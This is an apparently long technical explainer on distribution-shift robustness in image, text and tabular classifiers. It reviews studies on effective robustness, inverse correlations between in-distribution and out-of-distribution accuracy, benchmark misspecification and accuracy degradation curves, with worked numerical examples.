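The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, and a model's effective robustness is its height above that plane. Shi and colleagues fit the plane to models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two. The table gives effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

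| Models | ImageNet as the only ID test set | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Larger public CLIP models trained on LAION | +22.6 | +1.3 |

The single-test-set figures come from a baseline fitted to all the models together, so they are not directly comparable with those of Taori and colleagues. The drop is still large, especially for the public models, whose average error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6 with the extra variable. Adding a variable always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, but it does not necessarily improve predictions for other models, and the public models were not used to fit either baseline.

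This result changes how we interpret CLIP's advantage more than it changes the size of that advantage. The LAION models are better at recognising drawings than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. But the LAION test set probably contains renditions too, since LAION itself does, so accuracy on it already partly measures the ability to recognise them. CLIP does about as well on the shifted datasets as we would expect from its accuracy on both the ImageNet and LAION test sets.

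Averaging the weights of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version may be an exception. With LAION models, this method kept an average effective robustness of 4.7 points even with two ID test sets. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because the training distribution of such an averaged model is unclear.

Their method requires knowing what every model trained on, so it can't be used for models with private training data. It also assumes that the two ID test sets are closer to each other than to the shifted data. Errors in ImageNet's labels can also distort measurements of effective robustness. A model trained on ImageNet can learn to reproduce some of the wrong labels that Volkov and colleagues found in the test set, while a zero-shot model has less opportunity to do so. If this lowers the zero-shot model's ImageNet score more than its score on the shifted data, it exaggerates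 the model's effective robustness.

### Out of distribution for a web-trained model

The same test set can be out of distribution for one model and fairly ordinary for another, depending on their training data. Drawings, for example, are largely outside the training distribution of an ImageNet model, but not of a model trained on LAION. By the strictest count in the 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, renditions such as drawings make up at least 7.9% of deduplicated LAION and at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

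Nguyen and colleagues define a shift as the difference between two test distributions, such as ImageNet photographs and drawings, regardless of what data the model was trained on. This lets them compare any two models. But high effective robustness in this sense may mean only that the training data included many examples like those in the second test set.

The same ambiguity affects wildlife monitoring. The African cameras were new to the best system in Fergus's comparison, but its animal detector had been trained on such broad data that the kinds of scene may not have been new.

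Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the older corruption benchmark ImageNet-C has the same problem, because blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web. They designed six distortions that should be rare even there. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical strips. The new images are about 70 units from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, by a distance computed from CLIP's image features.

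Li and colleagues also take low accuracy as evidence that their images are further out of distribution. This reasoning is partly circular, since they adjusted the strongest distortions until either people or an image model could do no better than guess. Images can also be hard because a distortion has destroyed the information needed to recognise them. To check whether it had, they fine-tuned a large web-trained model on images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on the vertical strips and from 45% to 81% on the mosaics, so these images still contained much of the information. On images covered with unrelated picture patches, it rose from 25% to only 67%.

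Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory and found that the best models matched or beat the best human on most of the unfamiliar distortions, though people did better on the strongest vertical strips. The models' mistakes were not especially similar to people's, so the models probably relied on different cues. These results are good evidence that web-trained models can handle some images unlike those they trained on, and that their success does not depend only on familiarity.

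LAION-C's images are public, so they could end up in later training sets and no longer be unfamiliar to new models. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on them. Removing a whole style from the training data, as in the photograph-only experiment, gives a more lasting test but requires training a new model from scratch. Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial model whose training data are private, and the same problem applies to language models.

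## Where the correlation weakens or reverses

Effective robustness is only meaningful if ordinary models follow a clear trend, and under some shifts they don't. The best-known case is Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals. A classifier has to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. In the WILDS version, the test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Miller and colleagues found that among models with about 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

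### Models that agree on familiar data

Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so colours and textures vary between them. A classifier could recognise tumours partly by these colours and textures, or by the shape of the cells, which should look much the same everywhere. If both approaches work equally well on the training images, ordinary training doesn't favour the one that will also work at other hospitals, and the network's random starting weights may determine which it learns. Researchers call this problem underspecification.

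A small example gives almost the same numbers as Camelyon17. Suppose two features always have the same value in training, with class means of ±1.645 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that gives weight 1 − w to the first feature and w to the second has 95% ID accuracy for any w between 0 and 1. At the new hospital, the first feature is unchanged but the second is pure noise. OOD accuracy is 95% for w = 0, 88% for w = 0.5, 70% for w = 0.75 and 50% for w = 1, so these classifiers form a vertical line on a scatter plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy.

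The same thing happens with text. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Copies of a language model trained with different random seeds did about equally well on the standard test, but their accuracy varied widely on a second test.

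A spurious feature can make a model fail under shift even if it doesn't match the label perfectly in training. Training data usually include a minority of examples in which the feature points to the wrong label, such as cows on beaches. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) reports that a weaker spurious feature causes a similar failure only if this minority is smaller.

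### Inverse correlations on real datasets

Underspecification makes ID accuracy uninformative about OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues looked for an inverse correlation, in which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

They started with Camelyon17 and ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They then repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 classifiers at once and penalises them for responding to the same features, which gave about 24,000 more.

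Among the ordinary classifiers built on any one network, higher ID accuracy usually came with slightly lower OOD accuracy, although the differences in ID accuracy were small. The trend was obvious with the more varied classifiers. In some cases, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets with standard training methods and found some inverse correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on four. The inverse correlation was clear when a small language model sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories and the test abstracts came from a different period than the training abstracts. It was also clear on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset whose test images reverse the usual pairing of bird and background. For detecting toxic online comments, it was pronounced with fine-tuned networks but minimal with linear classifiers. On yearbook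 portraits from different periods, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

The tissue images and the abstracts are better evidence than Waterbirds and the comments that inverse correlations occur in ordinary data. Waterbirds reverses the pairing by design. For both Waterbirds and the comments, the researchers also measured accuracy on the group a model handles worst, which can fall while average OOD accuracy rises. Even on Camelyon17, the trade-off isn't inherent in the task, since the best published methods, which build in extra knowledge about the task, beat both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in this experiment.

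Earlier studies may have missed such cases because of how they chose their models. Researchers commonly keep the version of each model with the highest ID accuracy, and so discard any version with lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared, leaving only a vertical line. They also criticise another benchmark study for reporting no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy after tuning every method for ID accuracy and getting 98–99% for all of them.

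This mistake is hard to avoid because many models with lower ID accuracy also do worse on OOD data. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that, without labelled OOD data, there is no reliable way to identify the ones that do better.

### How the trade-off arises

Teney and colleagues prove that a trade-off can arise even in linear regression. In their model, some features have a stable relation to the target, while each spurious feature equals the target plus noise whose strength depends on the environment. Adding a spurious feature lowers the ID error but raises the OOD error if the noise strength changes enough.

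Suppose the only available feature is a spurious one equal to the target plus independent noise, and the target and noise both have variance 1 in training. The best weight for the feature is ½, which gives a mean squared error of ½, compared with 1 for always predicting the average. If the noise variance then changes to v, the error becomes ¼ + ¼v, so always predicting the average is more accurate when v is above 3.

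A similar calculation for classification shows how one group of models can produce a rising trend, a falling trend or both. Suppose a stable feature and a spurious one each have class means of ±1 and independent noise with variance 1. A classifier gives weight 1 to the stable feature and w to the spurious one. The shift multiplies the class means of the spurious feature by ρ, so ρ = 1 means no change, ρ = 0 means that the feature becomes useless, and ρ = −1 means that it points the wrong way. Then

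Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = (1 + w) / √(1 + w²),

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (1 + ρw) / √(1 + w²).

| Weight on the spurious feature (w) | ID accuracy | OOD, ρ = 0.5 | OOD, ρ = 0 | OOD, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 86.2% | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 0.75 | 91.9% | 86.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

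For ρ between 0 and 1, OOD accuracy is highest at w = ρ. When the shift halves the strength of the spurious feature (ρ = 0.5), OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy up to w = 0.5 and then falls, much as it did for some of the Camelyon17 networks. The correlation is positive across the first three classifiers and inverse across the last three, so a researcher who trained only one of these groups would miss the reversal.

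### Accuracy on the wrong line

Spurious features don't always reverse the trend in practice. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, planted such features in two image datasets. The slope turned negative only when many training labels were also wrong and the networks fitted those labels exactly.

Their first experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a spurious feature. It had four steps:

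1. They labelled each digit by whether it was below 5, then flipped some labels at random.
2. They coloured the digits to match these partly wrong labels. Colour was tied to the label for 70% of the images in one part of the training data and 35% in the other.
3. They trained three-layer networks, with widths from 16 to 2,048, until the networks reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.
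4. They tested the networks on digits with correct labels, where colour was tied to the label for only 10% of the images.

With few wrong labels, ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated across the networks. With many, the correlation was negative.

The second experiment used satellite images in 30 classes. Sanyal and colleagues made some labels more common in certain regions of the world, so that region became a spurious feature, and added label noise with probability 0.5. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks. ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated among networks that fitted the noisy labels exactly, and positively correlated among networks trained on clean labels. Among networks trained on the noisy labels without fitting them exactly, for example because training stopped early, the correlation was positive but weaker.

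A network can't learn wrong labels from the features that determine the correct label, so it has to memorise incidental details of individual images instead. This memorisation does little harm on ID data but makes the network sensitive to changes that would otherwise be irrelevant.

The accompanying theorem concerns a linear classifier that predicts the positive class when its score, the weighted sum of the features, is above zero. The shift leaves the informative features alone and moves only nuisance features, which have no real relation to the label. Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features. The theorem has three conditions:

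- **Sensitivity:** The size of the weight on each of these features is between τ and M, with τ above zero.
- **Misalignment:** On average, the shift pushes against the weights. The average push per feature, counting features with larger weights more, is at least γ.
- **Small margins:** No positive score is higher than C, where C is less than τγk.

If σ limits how much the shift varies at random in each feature, the probability that the shift turns a positive prediction into a negative one is at least

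1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / 2σ²M²).

In the proof, the average part of the shift lowers the score by at least τγk, which is enough to make any positive score negative. The random part could offset this drop, but it typically grows only as the square root of k, so it rarely does when k is large.

For example, if every nuisance weight is 0.1 and the shift moves each nuisance feature by 0.25 in the harmful direction, each one lowers the score by 0.025. An image that scored 1 before the shift is still classified correctly if the classifier uses 20 nuisance features, but not if it uses 100.

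More training data can therefore lower OOD accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues ran simulations with one informative feature and 299 nuisance features. When 20% of the labels were wrong, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier used more nuisance features to memorise the additional wrong labels. With clean labels, more data improved both.

The reversal is probably harder to produce in practice than in the simulations, because the researchers aimed each shift against the trained classifier's weights. When they varied the direction, the correlation was inverse only if the shift was within about 45 degrees of directly opposing the weights, and it became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to 90 degrees from the weights, which is why the Gaussian model of Miller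 and colleagues predicts a line. Label noise therefore reverses the trend only if something makes the shift oppose what the model has learned, as the planted colours and regions did in the image experiments. The satellite experiment also used far more label noise than the roughly 12% of wrong labels that Volkov and colleagues found in the ImageNet test set.

### Benchmarks that leave spurious features alone

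If a shift leaves a spurious feature as useful as before, a model that relies on it will do well on both the original and the shifted test sets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why so many benchmarks show accuracy on the line. They call these benchmarks misspecified because researchers use them to test whether models avoid spurious features, but the shifts never make such features harmful.

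*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and a model learned to use the tube as a cue. If a second hospital also X-rays most of its patients after treatment, the model will do well there too, but it will fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

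Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. The group's earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives one such condition: the correlation between the spurious features and the label must either reverse under the shift or become weak enough relative to the noise.

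In the classification example above, when the spurious feature keeps half its strength (ρ = 0.5), the classifier that gives it full weight is still more accurate than the one that ignores it, at 85.6% against 84.1%. A benchmark built on this shift would therefore rank the classifier that relies on the spurious feature higher. The ranking reverses only when ρ falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so a spurious feature can lose more than half its strength before benchmark results reveal which models depend on it.

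Salaudeen and colleagues checked datasets from WILDS and DomainBed, another widely used collection, and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They list the few that meet their conditions and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new datasets. A pandemic could change which patients a hospital X-rays, and when, so that cues like the chest tube no longer match the diagnosis. They also applied their framework to CivilComments, the collection of online comments that Teney and colleagues used, and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text too.

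Some researchers recommend preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This makes sense for testing methods that are supposed to ignore spurious features, but the lack of a line isn't enough to make a benchmark suitable. Accuracies can also fail to form a line because the models are too similar, the test set is too small or the task is underspecified. And a benchmark with a line may represent real use well if the spurious features will stay as useful in practice as they are in the test set.

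The best method may differ from one benchmark to another, even when the benchmarks are suitable. Ye and colleagues found that invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to ignore spurious features, was the most accurate of the methods tested on Colored MNIST. On two other datasets where spurious correlations change, it did no better than ordinary training.

### Subsets in which the trend reverses

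A benchmark's average can also hide harmful changes. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to find them. It gives every OOD image a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected images as negative as possible. A penalty keeps the number of selected images close to a chosen target. The researchers used one group of models to select the images and another to measure the correlation.

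The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation below −0.3.

| OOD data | Full test set | Largest reversed subset | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
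| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| One new camera from *Terra Incognita* | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the selected 77%. For the camera traps, it was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 photographs. The selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded ones looked more like the training data, with bobcats in daylight at the centre of the frame.

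These subsets can cover most of a test set even when the weaker model is rarely the only one that is right. Suppose that of 1,000 OOD images, two models are both right on 600 and both wrong on 200. Only the model with higher ID accuracy is right on another 150, and only the other model is right on the last 50. The first model's OOD accuracy is then 75%, and the second's is 65%. If we remove the 150 images that only the first model gets right, its accuracy on the remaining 850 is about 71%, compared with 76% for the second. The trend has reversed on 85% of the test set, although the weaker model has an advantage on only 5% of the images. An advantage of that size is normal, since Mania and Sra found dominance probabilities of up to 9% even among ImageNet classifiers that follow an almost perfect line.

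Still, the subsets reflect more than random noise. The reversal held for models not used to select the images. For the chest X-rays it held, more weakly, even when the models used for selection and those used for testing came from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Separate runs of the method for different subset sizes also tended to choose the same images. Among the chest X-rays, 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set had the label "Pleural Other", which covers certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

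It is less clear that spurious features cause the reversals. When an image is mislabelled, better models are more likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong, so a set of mislabelled images could produce an inverse correlation by itself. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out general difficulty and label noise as causes by testing the images that models most often got wrong, where the correlation was close to zero. But this control mainly covers images that nearly every model gets wrong, so mislabelled images on which models disagree could still contribute. The researchers wrote in a preprint that the usual positive correlation "is often" an artefact of averaging, but changed this to "can be" in the version published at NeurIPS.

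Vision-language models tested without further training did not show the reversal. Their accuracies on the ID data and the selected subsets had correlations of 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because these models had not been trained specifically on either set, or may have been trained on both.

### A survey of 172 dataset pairs

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) collected 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and fine-tuned over 31,000 networks for *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, which provides the broadest evidence on how often the correlation holds. ID and OOD accuracy tended to rise together, and ID accuracy was the best single predictor of OOD accuracy, but the relation depended heavily on the dataset.

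Teney and colleagues sort the scatter plots from this survey into four patterns. In some, the points follow a rising line. In others, they form a vertical line, because the models have similar ID accuracies but very different OOD accuracies, or a horizontal line, because every model does badly under the shift. The rest show no clear trend. Wenzel and colleagues found no case in which more accurate models were less robust.

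Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift: mild shifts produce a rising line, larger ones a vertical and then a falling line, and extreme ones a flat line at low accuracy. They call this ordering informal, and size alone doesn't determine the pattern, since the Gaussian model produces a nearly perfect line even under a very large shift. Ye and colleagues also caution that their scores for diversity shift and correlation shift don't measure how hard a shift is in absolute terms.

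The survey and the counterexamples are compatible. All the networks in the survey started from ImageNet pretraining, and the researchers varied them mainly through ordinary choices such as architecture and data augmentation. The survey is therefore a good guide for choosing among normally trained networks, for which higher ID accuracy usually comes with higher OOD accuracy. It is much weaker evidence that no other model would do better OOD, since such a model might come from an earlier stage of training or an unusual training method.

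Teney and colleagues show that such models exist on several datasets. They chose their five additional datasets without knowing what pattern to expect and found some inverse correlation on four of them, which suggests that it is not a fluke. But they say its frequency is hard to judge, and six datasets are too few to estimate it.

### Tabular data

In tabular data, the relation between inputs and labels often changes along with the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y∣X-Shifts* attributes changes in this relation to missing variables. For example, a model that predicts income from age and education, without information about local wages, will learn a relation that may be wrong in another state. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations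 and found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common kind. They warn that earlier findings about how methods perform may not hold under such changes.

A changed relation doesn't necessarily destroy the line. Suppose the task has two classes and the correct label changes for a share q of the cases, regardless of whether a model would have been right about them. A model with ID accuracy a is then right about the unchanged cases as often as before, and right about the changed ones whenever it would previously have been wrong:

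OOD accuracy = (1 − q)a + q(1 − a) = q + (1 − 2q)a.

If 10% of the labels in a two-class task flip at random, models with ID accuracies of 80% and 90% score 74% and 82%, which gives a slope of 0.8. The slope reaches zero when half the labels flip and is negative beyond that. The trend can reverse much sooner if the changes are concentrated among cases that only the better models used to get right. In the same example, the 90% model might have been right wherever the 80% model was, plus another 10% of cases. If the labels of exactly those extra cases flip, the 90% model falls to 80% and the 80% model rises to 90%.

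On real records, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rise together. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports a linear trend between the two across many kinds of model. Teney and colleagues found a notable inverse correlation on every dataset but one, which was also the closest to tabular data. It contains hospital records, stored as codes for diagnoses and treatments, and models predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital. The test records came from a different period. ID and OOD performance mostly rose together, and weighting the two classes equally in training clearly improved both. Choosing models by OOD instead of ID performance would have added only a marginal gain.

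## Accuracy as one shift is made stronger

A degradation curve tracks one model's accuracy as a shift gets stronger, whereas a scatter plot compares many models under the same shift. Most published curves are for image classifiers under synthetic shifts, whose severity researchers can set.

### ImageNet-C and its averaged score

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five severity levels, which gives 75 error rates for each model. To summarize them, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the model's error rates over the five levels of each corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error (mCE). Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions, since fog, for example, hides objects more often than a change in brightness does.

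A relative version of the score, relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images from its error rates on corrupted ones. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mCE was 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. But its relative mCE was 105%, so it lost slightly more accuracy to the corruptions than AlexNet did. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate in general.

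Averaging error rates over the five severities hides the shape of the curve, and subtracting the clean error doesn't restore it. Suppose two networks both have a clean error rate of 20%. Over the five severities, one has error rates of 28%, 36%, 44%, 52% and 60%, and the other has 20%, 20%, 20%, 80% and 80%. Both average 44%, so the networks get the same score with or without the subtraction, although the first network's error rises steadily while the second's stays at 20% through the third severity and then jumps to 80%.

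### How a steady shift makes a sharp drop

In the Gaussian model, gradually growing noise could leave accuracy steady for a while and then make it fall. A steady movement of the data towards the decision boundary has a similar effect. Suppose each test example has a margin, which is its distance from the classifier's decision boundary, counted as positive on the correct side. The margins are normally distributed with mean a and standard deviation 1. A shift of size d moves every example a distance bd towards the boundary. An example stays on the correct side if its margin is greater than bd, so

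accuracy at d = P(margin > bd) = Φ(a − bd).

With a = 2 and b = 1, this gives the following curve.

| Shift magnitude (d) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 84% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| Loss since the previous step, in points | – | 14 | 34 | 34 | 14 |

Every example moves by the same amount at every step, but accuracy falls more than twice as much in the second step as in the first. This is because most examples start about two units from the boundary, so they reach it at about the same time. The curve is steepest at d = a/b, where the average example crosses the boundary.

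A better classifier can look safe under mild shifts and then lose accuracy just as fast. With a = 3, the whole curve moves one step to the right, so accuracy is 99.9%, 98%, 84%, 50% and 16% at the same five magnitudes.

Accuracy drops more suddenly when the margins vary less. If their standard deviation were a quarter as large, accuracy would be almost 100% at d = 1, 50% at d = 2 and almost zero at d = 3. If it were much larger than it is now, accuracy would fall gradually. An example's failure point is the smallest shift magnitude at which the model gets it wrong, which here is its margin divided by b. A sudden drop in accuracy means that many examples have nearly the same failure point.

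On the probit scale, the curve becomes the straight line a − bd, which we can check against real data. If the examples are moving steadily towards the boundary, the probit of accuracy should fall by about the same amount at each step. This pattern should break down at low accuracies, because accuracy under the formula goes to zero, while a real ten-class classifier that guesses is still right about 10% of the time.

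### Noise on handwritten digits

Li and colleagues used NoisyMNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits, to test how quickly accuracy falls as noise increases. They added Gaussian noise to each pixel and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.08, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This gave one clean test set and ten noisy ones, each with 10,000 images. The models trained only on clean digits and on digits with the mildest noise.

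The study used ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to help models generalise to new data. It tested two architectures, a small four-layer network and the much larger ResNet-50, and ran each method 20 times with different settings. The table shows the three runs of each method that did best at a noise level of 0.32, and how those same models did at the next two levels.

| Training method | Small network: 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | ResNet-50: 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
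|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Mixup (blends training images) | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| CAD (hides which training set an image came from) | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 30.5% |
| VREx (evens out errors between training sets) | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Spectral decoupling (penalises large outputs) | 81.7% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

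The ordinary ResNet-50 was 97.4% accurate at 0.32, and someone who tested it there would probably have considered it safe. But it was wrong almost half the time when the shift was made two small steps stronger.

The table also shows why testing at one level is a poor way to choose between models. With the small network, Mixup and CAD were practically tied at level 0.32, but Mixup was more than 10 points ahead at 0.48. The best method also differed between architectures. Compared with ordinary training, Mixup made the small network much more robust but made ResNet-50 much less robust.

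Under ordinary training, ResNet-50 loses 13 points of accuracy and then 29, but on the probit scale the two losses are similar, at 0.95 and 0.87. This is close to what we would expect if the noise pushed the digits towards the decision boundary at a steady rate. For the small network the losses are 0.82 and 0.57. The second is smaller, perhaps because the network's accuracy was already getting closer to the 10% expected from guessing. Three measurements per network are too few to confirm the boundary-crossing model, but they don't require any special event between 0.32 and 0.48.

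Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the features that the models use. They made heat maps of the parts of each image that most influenced two of the models. The model with ordinary training relied on small local details, while the one trained with CAD relied more on the overall shape of the digit. Both kinds of feature work on clean images, but noise destroys local details first. The researchers describe this as a spurious correlation reaching its breaking point, which they say depends on the task and the shift.

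Local details fail earlier because they cover fewer pixels, so less of the noise averages out. Suppose a detector has to tell whether a pixel is black (0) or white (1), and it answers "white" for any value above 0.5. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.16, it is wrong about 0.1% of the time, with 0.32 about 6%, and with 0.48 about 15%. If we ignore the clipping of values below 0 or above 1, a detector that averages nine pixels of the same colour reduces the noise by a factor of three, so it is wrong only about 0.1% of the time even at 0.48.

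This explanation is compatible with the digit moving steadily towards the boundary. As the noise grows, the details that support the right answer become less reliable, and the digit's margin shrinks. The answer changes only when the margin reaches zero, which may be well after the details started to become unreliable.

### Training on strong shifts

Li and colleagues found that training on strong noise protects against milder noise. Models trained on clean and very noisy digits were generally more accurate at the noise levels in between than models trained on clean and slightly noisy digits.

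RotatedMNIST contains digits rotated by up to 80 degrees in steps of ten. Models trained on both upright and strongly rotated digits did well at the strongest rotations, but at the mildest ones they could be less accurate than models trained only on upright digits. The pattern was similar for a small network and ResNet-50, and most of the specialised training methods helped only a little.

The difference probably comes from what each shift does to an image. Noise gradually removes information, so a feature that still works under strong noise will usually work under weak noise too. Rotation moves the strokes but removes almost nothing, so a feature that detects a 7 lying on its side may not respond to a 7 that leans slightly. Training on both extremes may therefore not prepare a model for intermediate rotations, even though these are milder than the strongest rotation in the training data.

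### CLIP under noise

Large pretrained models often do better than smaller ones on natural shifts, as CLIP does on drawings, so their accuracy might also fall more slowly as a shift gets stronger. Li and colleagues tested this by freezing CLIP's image network and training a linear classifier on its outputs, using only clean digits.

CLIP with a ResNet-50 scored 98.1% on clean digits, but only 55.4% at the first noise step and 35.9% at the second. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on clean digits was about as accurate as this model on clean digits and more than 40 points more accurate at the first noise step. CLIP with a vision transformer also scored higher under noise, with 89.7% at the first step and 71.2% at the second. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet fell more steeply than the CLIP ResNet-50, from 98.4% on clean digits to 39.8% at the first step.

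CLIP's features still contained the information needed to read the digits. When the researchers fitted the linear classifier on equal numbers of clean digits and digits with the mildest noise, accuracy at that noise level rose from 55.4% to 95.9%. At the next level, which the classifier had not seen, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 86.3%. The early drop therefore occurred mostly because the classifier did not use the right features, and fitting it on mildly noisy digits as well moved the drop to a higher noise level.

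Li and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is rare in CLIP's training data. That alone can't explain why the first noise step lowered accuracy by 43 points on the digits, because it lowered the same network's accuracy by only 6 points on photographs of 15 bird species from ImageNet. The researchers conclude that the difference between the pretraining data and the new task also matters. Digits on a plain black background are already unlike most web images, and noise changes that background everywhere.

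The bird photographs also give a longer curve for testing the boundary-crossing model. The next table shows two forecasts based only on the accuracies on clean photographs and at the first noise step. One extends a straight line through those two points on the probit scale, and the other does so in percentage points.

| Noise | CLIP's accuracy | Forecast, probit scale | Forecast, percentage points |
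|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | – | – |
| 0.08 | 87.7% | – | – |
| 0.16 | 77.4% | 78% | 82% |
| 0.24 | 62.5% | 66% | 76% |
| 0.32 | 46.5% | 51% | 69% |
| 0.40 | 34.5% | 36% | 63% |
| 0.48 | 26.5% | 23% | 57% |

The probit forecast stays within five percentage points of the real accuracy throughout the decline, even though accuracy falls much less in the first step than it does later. The forecast made in percentage points is already 13 points too high at 0.24.

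This is one of the more favourable cases. For the transformer version of CLIP on the same photographs, the probit forecast at a noise level of 0.40 would be 76%, but the actual accuracy was 63%. For CLIP's ResNet-50 on the digits, the forecast at the second noise step would be 4%, but the model scored 36%. So a few measurements under mild noise can sometimes predict a steep fall under stronger noise, but the method can fail badly for the same network and kind of noise on different images.

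ImageNet pretraining gave better results than CLIP on the noisy bird images. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the ImageNet networks had already trained on all 15 species.

### Graded snow and cartoons

Noise and rotation are easy to control, but few users of an image classifier care about Gaussian noise itself. Real scenes change in ways that are harder to simulate, such as the amount of snow on the ground. *CNS-Bench* uses an image generator to produce such changes in small steps.

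The generator is Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture that matches a written description. For each combination of object and shift, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights that push the picture from "a fox", say, towards "a fox in heavy snow". They then multiplied these weights by a scale s before adding them to the original ones:

new weights = original weights + s × additional weights.

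At s = 0 the generator produces an ordinary fox, and as s increases the snow gets deeper. The additional weights are off for the first quarter of the process, when the generator sets the image's layout, so the fox stays in roughly the same place and pose. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, of which six are weather or dust and eight are styles such as cartoon, painting or tattoo. It has about 32,000 images at each of six values of s from 0 to 2.5.

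The generator may also spoil the object, and then an answer that doesn't match the label isn't the classifier's error. To remove such images, the researchers compared each picture with its description and with the unshifted original, using networks that had not trained on ImageNet. On a set of images labelled by people, this filter caught 88% of the spoiled pictures and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. Such a filter could understate the decline in accuracy by removing the hardest images, but for a ResNet-50 the accuracy curve on the filtered images was close to the one on images that people had checked.

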